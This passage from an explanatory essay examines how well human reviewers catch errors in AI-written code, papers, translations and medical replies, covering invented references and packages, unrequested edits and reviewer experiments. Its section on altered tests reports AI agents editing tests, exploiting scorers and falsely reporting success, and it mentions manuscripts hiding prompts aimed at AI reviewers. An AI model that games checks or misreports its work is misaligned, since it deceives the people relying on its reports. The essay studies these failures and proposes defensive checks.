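| Silly mistake | For example, both branches of a choice do the same thing | 10% |
| Hallucinated object | The code uses something that nobody defined | 10% |
| Incomplete generation | The code is empty or breaks off | 10% |
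| Wrong attribute | The code asks an object for a property it lacks | 9% |
| Non-prompted consideration | The code adds a step that nobody requested | 8% |
| Prompt-biased code | The code works only for the example in the request | 7% |
| Syntax error | The code breaks the rules of the language | 6% |
| Wrong input type | The code passes the wrong type of data to a function | 6% |

Several of these are ordinary human mistakes. Codex, the strongest of the three, made fewer syntax errors than the others, and its most common pattern was the missing corner case, at 24%. CodeRabbit's finding about error handling suggests that leaving out unusual cases was still a problem in 2025.

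Tambon and colleagues argued that people would rarely add a step nobody requested. In their example, Codex listed a program's command-line options in a single line of text, as asked, but also sorted them alphabetically, which made the result wrong. The argument is plausible, but the researchers labelled only model-written code and didn't count how often people add unrequested steps. Later writers have claimed a bigger difference than this evidence supports. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the ten patterns as different from human bugs, but also cite an earlier study which found that Codex made common mistakes that people make too.

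*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025, since extended to June 2026) reviewed 126 studies, of which 83% reported functional bugs, such as faulty logic, and 48% reported syntax errors. These are shares of studies, not of bugs, so they show which types recur but not how common each one is. The evidence also leans towards older models, since 85% of the studies examined OpenAI's GPT series and fewer than 10% examined Claude.

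The survey concluded that most types of bug in AI-written code also occur in human-written code. It treats hallucination, where a model produces something false or non-existent, as a cause of bugs rather than a type. It therefore puts a call to an invented function in the same category as a call to a real function with the wrong inputs.

### What a shared category can hide

Grouping calls that have wrong inputs with calls to nonexistent functions is reasonable for someone fixing the bug, because both need correcting. It is less helpful for predicting whether a reviewer will notice the bug. A reviewer may spot wrong inputs to a function they know, but may not check whether an unfamiliar function exists.

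Codex's unwanted sorting raises the same problem. Under ODC it would probably count as an Algorithm defect, along with a loop that stops too late. Programmers learn to check where loops stop, but sorting a list looks like a helpful addition, and a reviewer would have to compare the code with the request to see that it was wrong. A static analyser would be unlikely to flag it either, because sorting a list is normal code.

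A scheme that sorts defects by how to fix them has a category for almost every defect, whether a person or a model made it, so CodeRabbit's finding that no category was unique to AI is weaker evidence of resemblance than it sounds. The choice of rules can also hide differences. Cotroneo and colleagues analysed functions in isolation from their projects and therefore excluded the rule that reports failed imports, so their counts couldn't include invented software packages.

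Records of human bugs also depend on which bugs people notice. *PROBE* (2026) sorted bugs into 33 types to compare those that coding agents found in software with those that its maintainers had fixed. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors, and tended to find bugs that caused visible failures or contradicted the documentation. Most of the agents' additional findings were real bugs. A checklist based on past fixes may therefore place too little emphasis on subtle calculation errors, even for human-written code.

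A different mix of warnings is equally weak evidence that serious bugs differ. Suppose analysers report 100 problems in a person's code and 100 in a model's, and 95 of each are matters of style. If the style problems had nothing in common, the two profiles would overlap by at most 5%, even if the five serious bugs were of exactly the same types. Style warnings also matter less to how often human reviewers catch errors, because a team can run the analyser on every change and leave reviewers to look for other problems.

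Bugs that resemble human ones may not be easier to catch. Tambon and colleagues surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers, who considered most of the ten bug patterns easy to diagnose. According to Gao and colleagues, the hard patterns included misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and missed corner cases, which were also the most like developers' own mistakes. The respondents were giving opinions about early models, and nobody measured how many of the bugs they would have found.

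## Audits and cases of errors that standard checklists do not ask about

Defect counts include only the types of error that someone has already defined. To learn what else reviewers miss, researchers study individual cases or audit a large body of published work for one problem. Many known cases involve something reviewers take on trust, such as the existence of a cited paper or an agent's report that it ran tests.

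### Invented references

An invented reference usually looks real. It may name a real scholar and a real journal for an article that does not exist. Reviewers who assume the author has seen the source have no reason to look it up.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in 53 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025, so at least 1% of the accepted papers had passed review with a fabricated citation. The detection company GPTZero found over 50 fabricated citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, another AI conference. Reviewers had given some of those papers 8 out of 10, and GPTZero reported that three to five reviewers had read each one. These reviewers were experts on the systems that invent references, but their expertise would not have helped them catch an invented reference unless they looked it up.

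Invented references are becoming more common in other fields too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers containing them at three language-processing conferences over 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

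The largest audit, which Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported in a letter to The Lancet, covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references* (2026), they found that one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Even if human carelessness and fraud caused every case in 2023, the same rate would explain only about a tenth of the cases in early 2026.

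According to R&D World, 2,564 of the flagged papers had one or two invented references and 246 had three or more. The papers included 79 systematic reviews, which doctors may rely on when they write treatment guidelines. Journals had retracted or corrected 1.6% of the flagged papers, none of them because of the invented references.

Human authors sometimes cite papers that don't exist. In 2017, Anne-Wil Harzing, who studies research publishing, described an article that a publisher had made up to illustrate its reference format. It had collected nearly 400 citations, many of them probably from authors who forgot to delete the example. *Read Before You Cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) used misprints that authors had copied from one another to estimate that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it.

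A much more common human error is to cite a real paper for something it doesn't say. Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies of medical articles and found that about 17% of statements with a citation misreported the source, roughly half of them seriously. By comparison, if each paper has 40 references, one invented reference in every 277 papers is about one in 11,000 references. A reader who looks up a medical citation is therefore far more likely to find that the author misreported a real source than that the source doesn't exist.

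It can also be hard to tell which kind of error a bad reference is. The *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its editors in which at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted it in November 2026, when the editors could not explain the errors. In another case that Retraction Watch reported, a Swedish professor accused of including invented references in a book said they were "ordinary editing mistakes", and the national misconduct board dismissed the case.

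Courts have a better chance of finding invented references, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every case. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an airline's lawyers could not find six decisions that the other side had cited. The judge ordered the lawyers who had cited them to produce copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court cases involving AI-invented material.

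### Invented quotations

An editor takes quotation marks to mean that the reporter heard the words or copied them from a document. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a software library, because it attributed to him AI-generated sentences that he had never written. Shambaugh noticed the error when he read the published article.

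Invented quotations are a particular risk when a reporter uses a model to summarise sources. In a study published in February 2025, the BBC tested four AI assistants on questions about the news. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to a BBC article, 13% were altered or absent from that article. Those assistants are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Human journalists have invented quotations on a large scale. The New Republic found fabrications in 27 of the 41 articles that Stephen Glass wrote for it in the 1990s. Glass got past the magazine's fact-checkers by forging the notes they used to verify his work. When a reporter trusts a model's summary, nobody has forged notes to support it, so comparing each quotation with the recording or document would expose the invented ones. Magazine fact-checkers already make this comparison, but less thorough outlets would have to add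 it.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build on packages, bundles of code that others have published in public registries. Reviewers assume that a package named in the code exists and that the programmer chose it. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

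A missing package normally stops the installation. The danger is that an attacker can register the invented name and put malicious code there, so that the installation succeeds. This is easier because models repeat many of the names they invent. When Spracklen and colleagues ran the same prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came up every time.

In 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that language models kept recommending. It had more than 30,000 downloads within three months. Lanyado also found the name in the installation instructions of a public Alibaba project, so at least one team had published the wrong name without noticing.

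The nearest human equivalent to a language model inventing a package name is a programmer mistyping one. Attackers have long exploited such typing mistakes by registering misspellings of popular package names. A reviewer may spot a misspelling of a familiar name, but an invented name can be spelled correctly and sound sensible. Once an attacker has registered the invented name, looking it up in the registry no longer reveals the error. A team needs a list of approved packages, or a rule that someone checks the owner and age of each new package.

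### Unrequested changes to a document

An editor who asks an author to fix the third paragraph doesn't expect the ninth to change. Human authors usually leave text alone unless they have a reason to change it, so the reviewer of a revised draft can concentrate on the revisions. A model that reproduces a whole document to make one change may alter other passages.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured document corruption using pairs of edits that should restore the original, such as splitting a ledger into categories and then merging it again. By the end of a long series of edits, the best of the 19 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were mostly few but severe, and they accumulated from one edit to the next. Nobody checked the documents between edits, and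 a single request would do much less damage.

Copy editors sometimes do something similar when they "correct" an unusual word that was right. Ordinary software does it too. Microsoft Excel converts some gene names, such as SEPT2, into dates, and Ziemann and colleagues (2016) found such errors in about a fifth of the genetics papers with gene lists in Excel files. Authors, reviewers and editors had missed them, although geneticists had known about the problem for over a decade.

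A program that compares two versions of a document and marks every difference will find all such changes. Code reviewers already have this view, because a pull request displays each changed line, and editors of prose can get it from a word processor. The comparison is much less useful when the request was to rewrite the whole text in a simpler style, because nearly every sentence will be marked and the reviewer must check each one for altered meaning.

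### Altered tests and false reports of success

An agent that can't make a program pass its tests can appear successful by editing the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or reporting that it has finished when it hasn't. Code reviewers normally treat passing tests as evidence that the code works, and assume the author's description of the work is honest.

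METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 tried to exploit the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one attempt, the model searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. On a larger set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR thought the rates might differ because the research tasks let models see how the scoring worked.

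Developers also test their models on impossible coding tasks, where any apparent success must involve cheating. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples. The first figure counts attempts to cheat and the second counts false reports, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both companies have since released newer models.

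False reports would be far less common in ordinary work than these rates suggest, because most ordinary tasks are possible. Suppose 5 of every 100 tasks a team gives an agent can't be done as described, and the agent falsely reports success on 29% of those. The team would receive about 1.5 false reports per 100 tasks. This low rate may be worse for a reviewer than a higher one, because anyone who has read 60 honest reports in a row will probably stop checking them.

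Volkswagen's diesel emissions scheme is a close human equivalent. Engineers wrote software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. The company sold about 11 million of these cars before regulators exposed the scheme in 2015, after university researchers measured emissions on the open road. Independent testing also works on agents. A team can keep its tests where the agent can't edit them, hold back some that the agent has never seen, and rerun them all itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

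### A sign error in three mathematics papers

Today's strongest models make some errors that every reviewer knows. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

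OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. By then it had withdrawn or changed 17 of the 722, or about 2%. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and withdrew papers it could not repair. The report doesn't identify who or what found the sign error, so it could have been an outside reader, OpenAI staff or another model.

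Mathematicians often make sign errors, and referees know to look for them. But few referees have to review 722 papers at once, and few new papers attract so many expert readers on their first day. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly reviewers would find the same error in a paper that received little attention.

A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI published code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, with about 45% of the manuscripts. The three withdrawn papers had none, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Lean is appealing because it can reduce repeated manual checking, which no mathematician could do for every result they rely on.

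A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because it also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Failed attempts to prove the statement would reveal this mistake, but Lean would accept a proof of a misstatement that happened to be true.

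Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper was about Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, and its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had confirmed its main theorem.

Even so, a proof checker greatly reduces how much people have to read. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Lean, of which around 5,600 contain the definitions a person needs to check. At Fagan's pace of 125 lines an hour, reading those definitions would take about 45 hours, compared with 2,000 for all the lines. Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked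 some of those definitions.

Somebody also has to run the checker, which can take more memory than a reviewer's own computer has. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He could not confirm that the code compiled until the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### How far new checks would help

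One response to these cases is to add a few items to the checklist. Excel's gene-name errors and Volkswagen's emissions cheating also surprised people, and reviewers now know about both. Checks exist for most of the error types above, and a computer can do much of the checking, but each check has a limit.

| Error | Check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Look up every reference | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
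| Invented quotation | Compare it with the recording or document | Accurate words taken out of context |
| Invented package | Allow only approved packages | An approved package used wrongly |
| Unrequested change | Mark all differences between versions | A changed meaning in a passage the model was asked to rewrite |
| Altered test | Lock the tests and hold some back | Faults in cases that no test covers |
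| False report of success | Run the work again | Unfinished work that only an expert could recognise as unfinished |
| Wrong step in a proof | Use a proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the one in the paper |

The reply is strongest for references, where the question has a yes-or-no answer, but looking them up still takes some human work. In the computing education audit, the first search produced 464 candidates. The researchers checked them by hand and could confirm only 30 as inventions. If each candidate took five minutes, they would have spent more than an hour per confirmed invention. Most of the rest were presumably real works with garbled details or works that are hard to find online. Checking one paper with 40 references takes little work, and the author could do it before submitting.

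The reply is weakest for judgements that no program can make. A model's output may describe a set of interviews as "thoroughly analysed" when the most awkward ones were ignored, and running the analysis again won't reveal the omission. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians complained that two of OpenAI's results from August 2026 used earlier ideas without proper citation. Lean had checked both proofs. Looking up every listed reference would also not have revealed the missing ones, which only someone who knew the earlier work could have noticed.

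New checks will change which errors remain. If developers build reference lookup into their models, invented references should become rare, and most of the remaining citation errors will be misreports of real sources. Human authors make the same kind of error, and reviewers have never been good at catching it.

Some errors also get through because nobody carries out the check that would catch them. In 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper on autism with an AI-generated figure that included a bicycle and nonsense words as labels. *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* notes that two reviewers had apparently missed this over two rounds of review. Anyone who looked at the figure for a few seconds would have seen that something was wrong, so catching it didn't require a new checklist item, and the strangeness of model errors can't explain the failure.

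People also produce problems that no checklist covers. In surveys that Fanelli combined in 2009, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once. A newer trick is to hide instructions to AI reviewers in a manuscript. Retraction Watch describes a paper with a request for a good review inside a graph, in tiny letters that matched the graph's colour. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found it because he was searching for hidden prompts.

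### Errors that produce no cases

Audits and cases record only the errors that somebody found, and some types are much easier to find than others. Anyone with a search engine can show that a reference is invented, but showing that an author misread a real source requires reading the source. Suppose models made 1,000 errors of each type, and readers exposed 50% of the invented references and 2% of the misreadings. The record would contain 500 invented references and 20 misreadings, so models would appear to invent references far more often than they misread sources.

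The same bias makes model errors look less like human errors than they are, because the errors that attract attention are the ones no person would have made. A journalist will write about a lawyer who cited nonexistent cases, but probably not about one whose AI-written brief slightly overstated a real case.

The cases also leave out the errors that reviewers caught. Reviewers missed the invented references in the 53 NeurIPS papers, but nobody knows how many others they spotted and had removed before acceptance. If they had caught 900 and missed only the 100 in these papers, the catch rate would be 90%, but it would be zero if they had caught none. The number of misses is also uncertain, because Topaz called the Lancet figures conservative underestimates.

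## Experiments on people who check model output

An experiment can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch because the researchers choose what the reviewers read and can count the errors in it beforehand. Audits and cases can't measure this.

### What a decisive experiment would need

In a decisive experiment, the same reviewers would check matched pieces of work by people and by models, without being told who wrote each piece. The researchers would know every error in each piece and compare how often reviewers caught each type of error in the human and model work.

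Reviewers vary so widely that two separate groups could differ by luck, so the same people should review both human and model work. If they know that a model wrote a text, they may search harder or less hard than usual, regardless of its errors. Researchers have to compare catch rates for each type of error, because an overall rate wouldn't show whether a gap came from the mix of errors or from how well reviewers spot each type. They would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who queried every sentence would catch every error.

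Such an experiment has to be large. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of one type of error in human work and 20% in model work, and call each occasion on which one reviewer reads one error a reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many readings for each kind of author:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

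An experiment with five types of error and two kinds of author would need 2,900 readings, or 145 reviewers who each read work containing 20 errors. This is only a rough guide because the formula treats all readings as independent, and readings by the same person are not.

None of the studies below meets all of these conditions. The closest ones come from translation.

### Editors of human and machine translations

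Professional translators often revise each other's work, and many now also correct machine output. Li and Daems (2025) note in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality* that some scholars argue the two tasks are becoming more alike as machine translation improves.

In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020), ten in-house translators at an insurance company edited documents in which half of the segments came from professional translators and half from a machine translation system. Fischer and Läubli told the in-house translators that a machine had translated everything, so that they wouldn't try to guess which segments were machine-translated or judge those segments more harshly.

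The editors flagged wrong terminology in 53 of 631 human segments and 73 of 636 machine segments. They flagged omissions in 19 human and 18 machine segments, and typographical problems in 16 human and 13 machine segments. None of these differences was statistically significant in any of the three language pairs. The editors changed significantly more of the machine segments in the English and French documents, but slightly more of the human segments in the Italian one.

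Nobody had established how many errors the segments contained, so these counts don't give catch rates. If the human segments had 20 omissions and the machine segments had 40, the editors would have caught nearly all of the human omissions and less than half of the machine ones. The system predates today's language models. Mixing two translations can also create errors that neither had. In the French document, for instance, the human translator and the system used different terms for a sole proprietorship, and an editor flagged the inconsistency.

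*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) describes an experiment in which 17 professional reviewers revised human translations, corrected machine translations and raw machine output. Their instructions mentioned that a text might be unedited machine output, but asked them to fix only true errors. In Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, Tamchyna, one of the researchers, says the team had expected reviewers to change the raw output much more than the versions that people had already corrected, and found it "quite striking" that they didn't. Tamchyna suspected that the reviewers expected the translations to be correct.

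A later experiment at Google did find a large difference in how much people edit. In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) had linguists edit English-to-German translations written by professionals and by GPT-4. Expert raters then marked the errors in each version, and the researchers converted these into a score, where lower is better.

| | Human translation | GPT-4 translation |
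|---|---|---|
| Error score before editing | 3.79 | 3.30 |
| Segments the editors changed | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Error score after editing | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| Change in number of major errors | −2.7% | −4.3% |

The editors changed almost twice as many segments in GPT-4's translations as in the human ones, although GPT-4's were better before editing. Liu and colleagues suggest that people overlook errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar, while unfamiliar patterns in machine text make errors stand out. If so, the strangeness of model errors could make them easier for reviewers to catch, whereas most people worry that it makes them harder to catch.

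The number of major errors gives little support to this explanation. Before editing, the human translations had 263 and GPT-4's had 211, so the percentages in the table amount to net falls of about 7 and 9 errors respectively. Most of the editors' changes must have been to smaller problems, and GPT-4's translations had more of these, with 891 minor errors against 745 in the human translations. The net falls also don't show how many errors the editors fixed and how many they introduced.

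The results were quite different when a model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, did the editing. It removed about 73 of the 263 major errors in the human translations, but left GPT-4's translations with about 18 more major errors than before. This fits the evidence that models share mistakes, and suggests that a model may be more useful for reviewing human work than for reviewing another model's.

Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, repeated a 2014 experiment with the same source text but a newer kind of translation system. Students corrected a smaller share of the newer system's errors, and Yamada suggested that those errors were harder to correct because they were more like human ones. But the experiment compared two machine translation systems and included no human translation. The newer system may have stopped making the errors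 that were easiest to correct, which would lower the correction rate even if the remaining errors were no more like human ones.

### Code that reviewers believe a model wrote

Eye-tracking studies of code review have mostly tested the effect of knowing, or believing, that a machine wrote the code. Bertram and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when a patch was labeled as automated. Tang and colleagues (2024) studied developers who checked and repaired code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Those who knew a model had written the code searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments.

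In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of labelling code as AI-generated from the effect of the code itself. They recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, and gave each of them four Python files to review as pull requests. All the code came from two open-source projects and had been written by people before ChatGPT or Copilot existed. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. They rotated the labels so that different participants saw the same passage with and without one.

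The eye tracker recorded fixations, when the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Fixations show how long someone spends processing a passage. Khojah and colleagues treated short saccades as a sign of thorough, line-by-line reading.

Participants fixated for longer on passages with the AI label. The label added about 5 seconds (33%) on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements between fixations didn't change, so by this measure they had only reviewed it for longer.

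In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had used the same approach and criteria for all the code. The other 12 had changed their criteria in different ways. Participants who trusted AI more expected sound logic and poor style, so they concentrated on readability and consistency. Those who trusted it less concentrated on logic, and one developer said the range of mistakes models make "is much broader than a human". The same label could therefore lead one reviewer to catch more logic errors and another to catch fewer.

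The label also changed how some participants interpreted odd code. A game developer said strangely complex code probably had a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but looked suspicious if an AI did. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some to understand the code and others to check whether it did what the prompt asked. Comparing the code with the prompt could expose errors such as Codex's unrequested sorting, which are hard to see in the code alone.

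None of these results is a catch rate. Khojah and colleagues put faults into every file but didn't measure how many the participants found, and they told participants beforehand that nobody would assess their performance. They cite an earlier study in which longer fixations on faulty code were associated with finding more bugs, so the extra time may have helped. Participants may also have spent it comparing the code with the prompt or rereading correct lines. The files averaged 77 lines and participants had ten minutes for each, so anyone who read a whole file read at least 460 lines an hour, nearly four times the pace Fagan proposed for individual study.

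People wrote all the code in the experiment, so it can't show how reviewers handle a model's actual mistakes. It does show why a decisive experiment would have to hide whether a person or a model wrote the code. If reviewers spend up to 60% longer on code because of a label, a study that compared labelled model code with unlabelled human code couldn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the errors.

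### Doctors who check drafted messages

Some medical experiments do measure whether reviewers catch errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a serious error. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

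At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. Those doctors had evidently read the draft closely enough to want to change something.

Eighteen of the 20 doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 believed its drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

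The experiment did not include human-written drafts for comparison. A colleague's drafts would also have been mostly fine, and might have had the same effect. Journal reviewers in the BMJ trial missed about 70% of the major errors in papers, so a miss rate of 65% or more could reflect how people ordinarily review. Doctors also don't normally check a colleague's replies to patients, because they write their own. To judge whether the AI tool makes patients less safe, the researchers would need to know how many of the 20 doctors would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had started with only the parent's message. The experiment also had only 80 readings (20 doctors reading four errors each), too few to compare types of error.

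Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, compared ratings of model and human replies, but did not measure how many errors the raters caught. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals judged ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They rated the model's replies as more readable and empathetic, and their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. This could mean that the replies were equally accurate, or that the model's had more errors and the raters missed them.

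The raters also guessed who had written each reply. They were right about 73% of GPT-3.5's replies but only 50% of the doctors', so removing the author's name only partly hides authorship. A decisive experiment should record reviewers' guesses and check whether the share of errors they catch depends on who they think wrote the reply.

People who check AI-drafted clinical notes seem to do much better, at least with speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Anyone checking a dictated note can compare it with the recording or their memory of the appointment, whereas a doctor reading a drafted reply has to work out independently what it should have said. Omissions are particularly hard to spot, according to the review, because the reader has to notice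 that something is missing. The clot and ketoacidosis drafts both contained omissions. But human colleagues leave things out too, and the improvement was in notes made by speech recognition, so neither finding shows whether it matters that a model, rather than a person, wrote the text.

### Evaluators who accept plausible answers

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) examined why people accept wrong answers. Over three rounds, three evaluators judged answers by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat to 23 prompts, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. Two analysts then judged the same answers before reading the evaluators' comments.

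The evaluators tended to favor longer answers and answers with more references, whether or not the references were relevant or real. On a question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the information in Gemini's answer was no better. Another evaluator criticized an answer for giving only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the prompt had asked for one.

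In the last round, the prompts mentioned things that didn't exist, to provoke errors. One prompt asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly stated that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field, which the researchers considered speculative and misleading. None of the evaluators reported this, although they knew the purpose of the study. Evaluators also disagreed about errors they could all see. Two evaluators mentioned that an answer about a journey lacked a train timetable. One of them gave it the lowest score for relevance and the other a middling score, while the third gave it the highest without comment.

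These examples show that surface plausibility can sway evaluators, but not that it does so more in model text than in human text. The study included no human-written answers, and a long one with many footnotes might have impressed the evaluators just as much. The three evaluators belonged to the research team, and Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the overwhelming workload probably made the evaluators rely more on such cues. The study reports no catch rate, and newer models may handle the same prompts correctly.

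### Seeded errors and natural ones

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are, and can put the same types into human and model work. But the planted errors reflect the researchers' own idea of what mistakes look like. People make slips like the typo in the medicine's name more often than current language models do, so the doctors' failure to spot it is weak evidence of how they would handle a model's usual errors.

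A seeded error may be easier to find than a natural one because it doesn't fit the text around it. If a researcher changes a figure in the results, the discussion may still refer to the original. A model that gets the figure wrong while writing will often base the discussion on the wrong figure, so the text will be consistent. But seeded errors can be harder to find than natural ones if the researcher chooses subtle ones.

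An experimenter could report almost any catch rate by changing the mix of bugs that reviewers are given. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments that show the same problem, although the reviewers were AI models, not people. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that ends at the wrong point, in every run. Other bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a field, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days. Detection rates for such bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model.

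Natural errors avoid this problem, but somebody has to find them all first. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) counts what two groups did with errors that translation systems had made unprompted:

| | Language-technology experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Errors changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Errors left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Share corrected | 72% | 54% |
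| Correct passages made wrong | 33 | 26 |

Both groups corrected a larger share of the errors than the doctors or the journal reviewers did, perhaps because they could compare every sentence with the original. The two groups' rates differed by 18 percentage points, which is also a reason for caution when comparing catch rates from studies with different reviewers. Although the errors were natural, the texts included no human translations, so the results don't show whether the groups would have done better with a person's mistakes.

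The total number of natural errors is always an estimate. If one expert finds 40 errors in a text and another independently finds 30, with 20 in common, the standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Reviewers who caught 30 would have a catch rate of 50%. But experts' findings usually overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. If the text really contained 90 errors, the catch rate would be 33%. When experts are worse at recognising model errors than human ones, this method will especially overstate the catch rate for model errors.

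An experiment could combine the advantages of both methods by collecting natural errors from people and from models and inserting each kind into both human and model text. If reviewers missed the model's errors in both kinds of text, the errors themselves would be the problem. If they missed both kinds of error more often in the model's text, the surrounding text would be the cause.

Even this design would leave the frequency of errors unrealistic. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, more than a fifth of the drafts had a serious error. A doctor who notices one early may read the rest more warily, and so catch a larger share of errors than in an inbox where serious errors are rare. On the other hand, no real patient was waiting for a reply, so some doctors may have taken less care than usual.

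## What happens to review when models write the work

Records of everyday review avoid some of the problems of experiments. The errors occur at their natural rate, and real users suffer if reviewers miss them. But nobody knows how many errors the work contained, so these records can't show what share the reviewers caught. They show whether anyone reviewed a change, how long the review took, how much the reviewers wrote and sometimes whether the project later reversed it. The best records come from software, because sites such as GitHub store each review.

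### Whether anyone reviews the change

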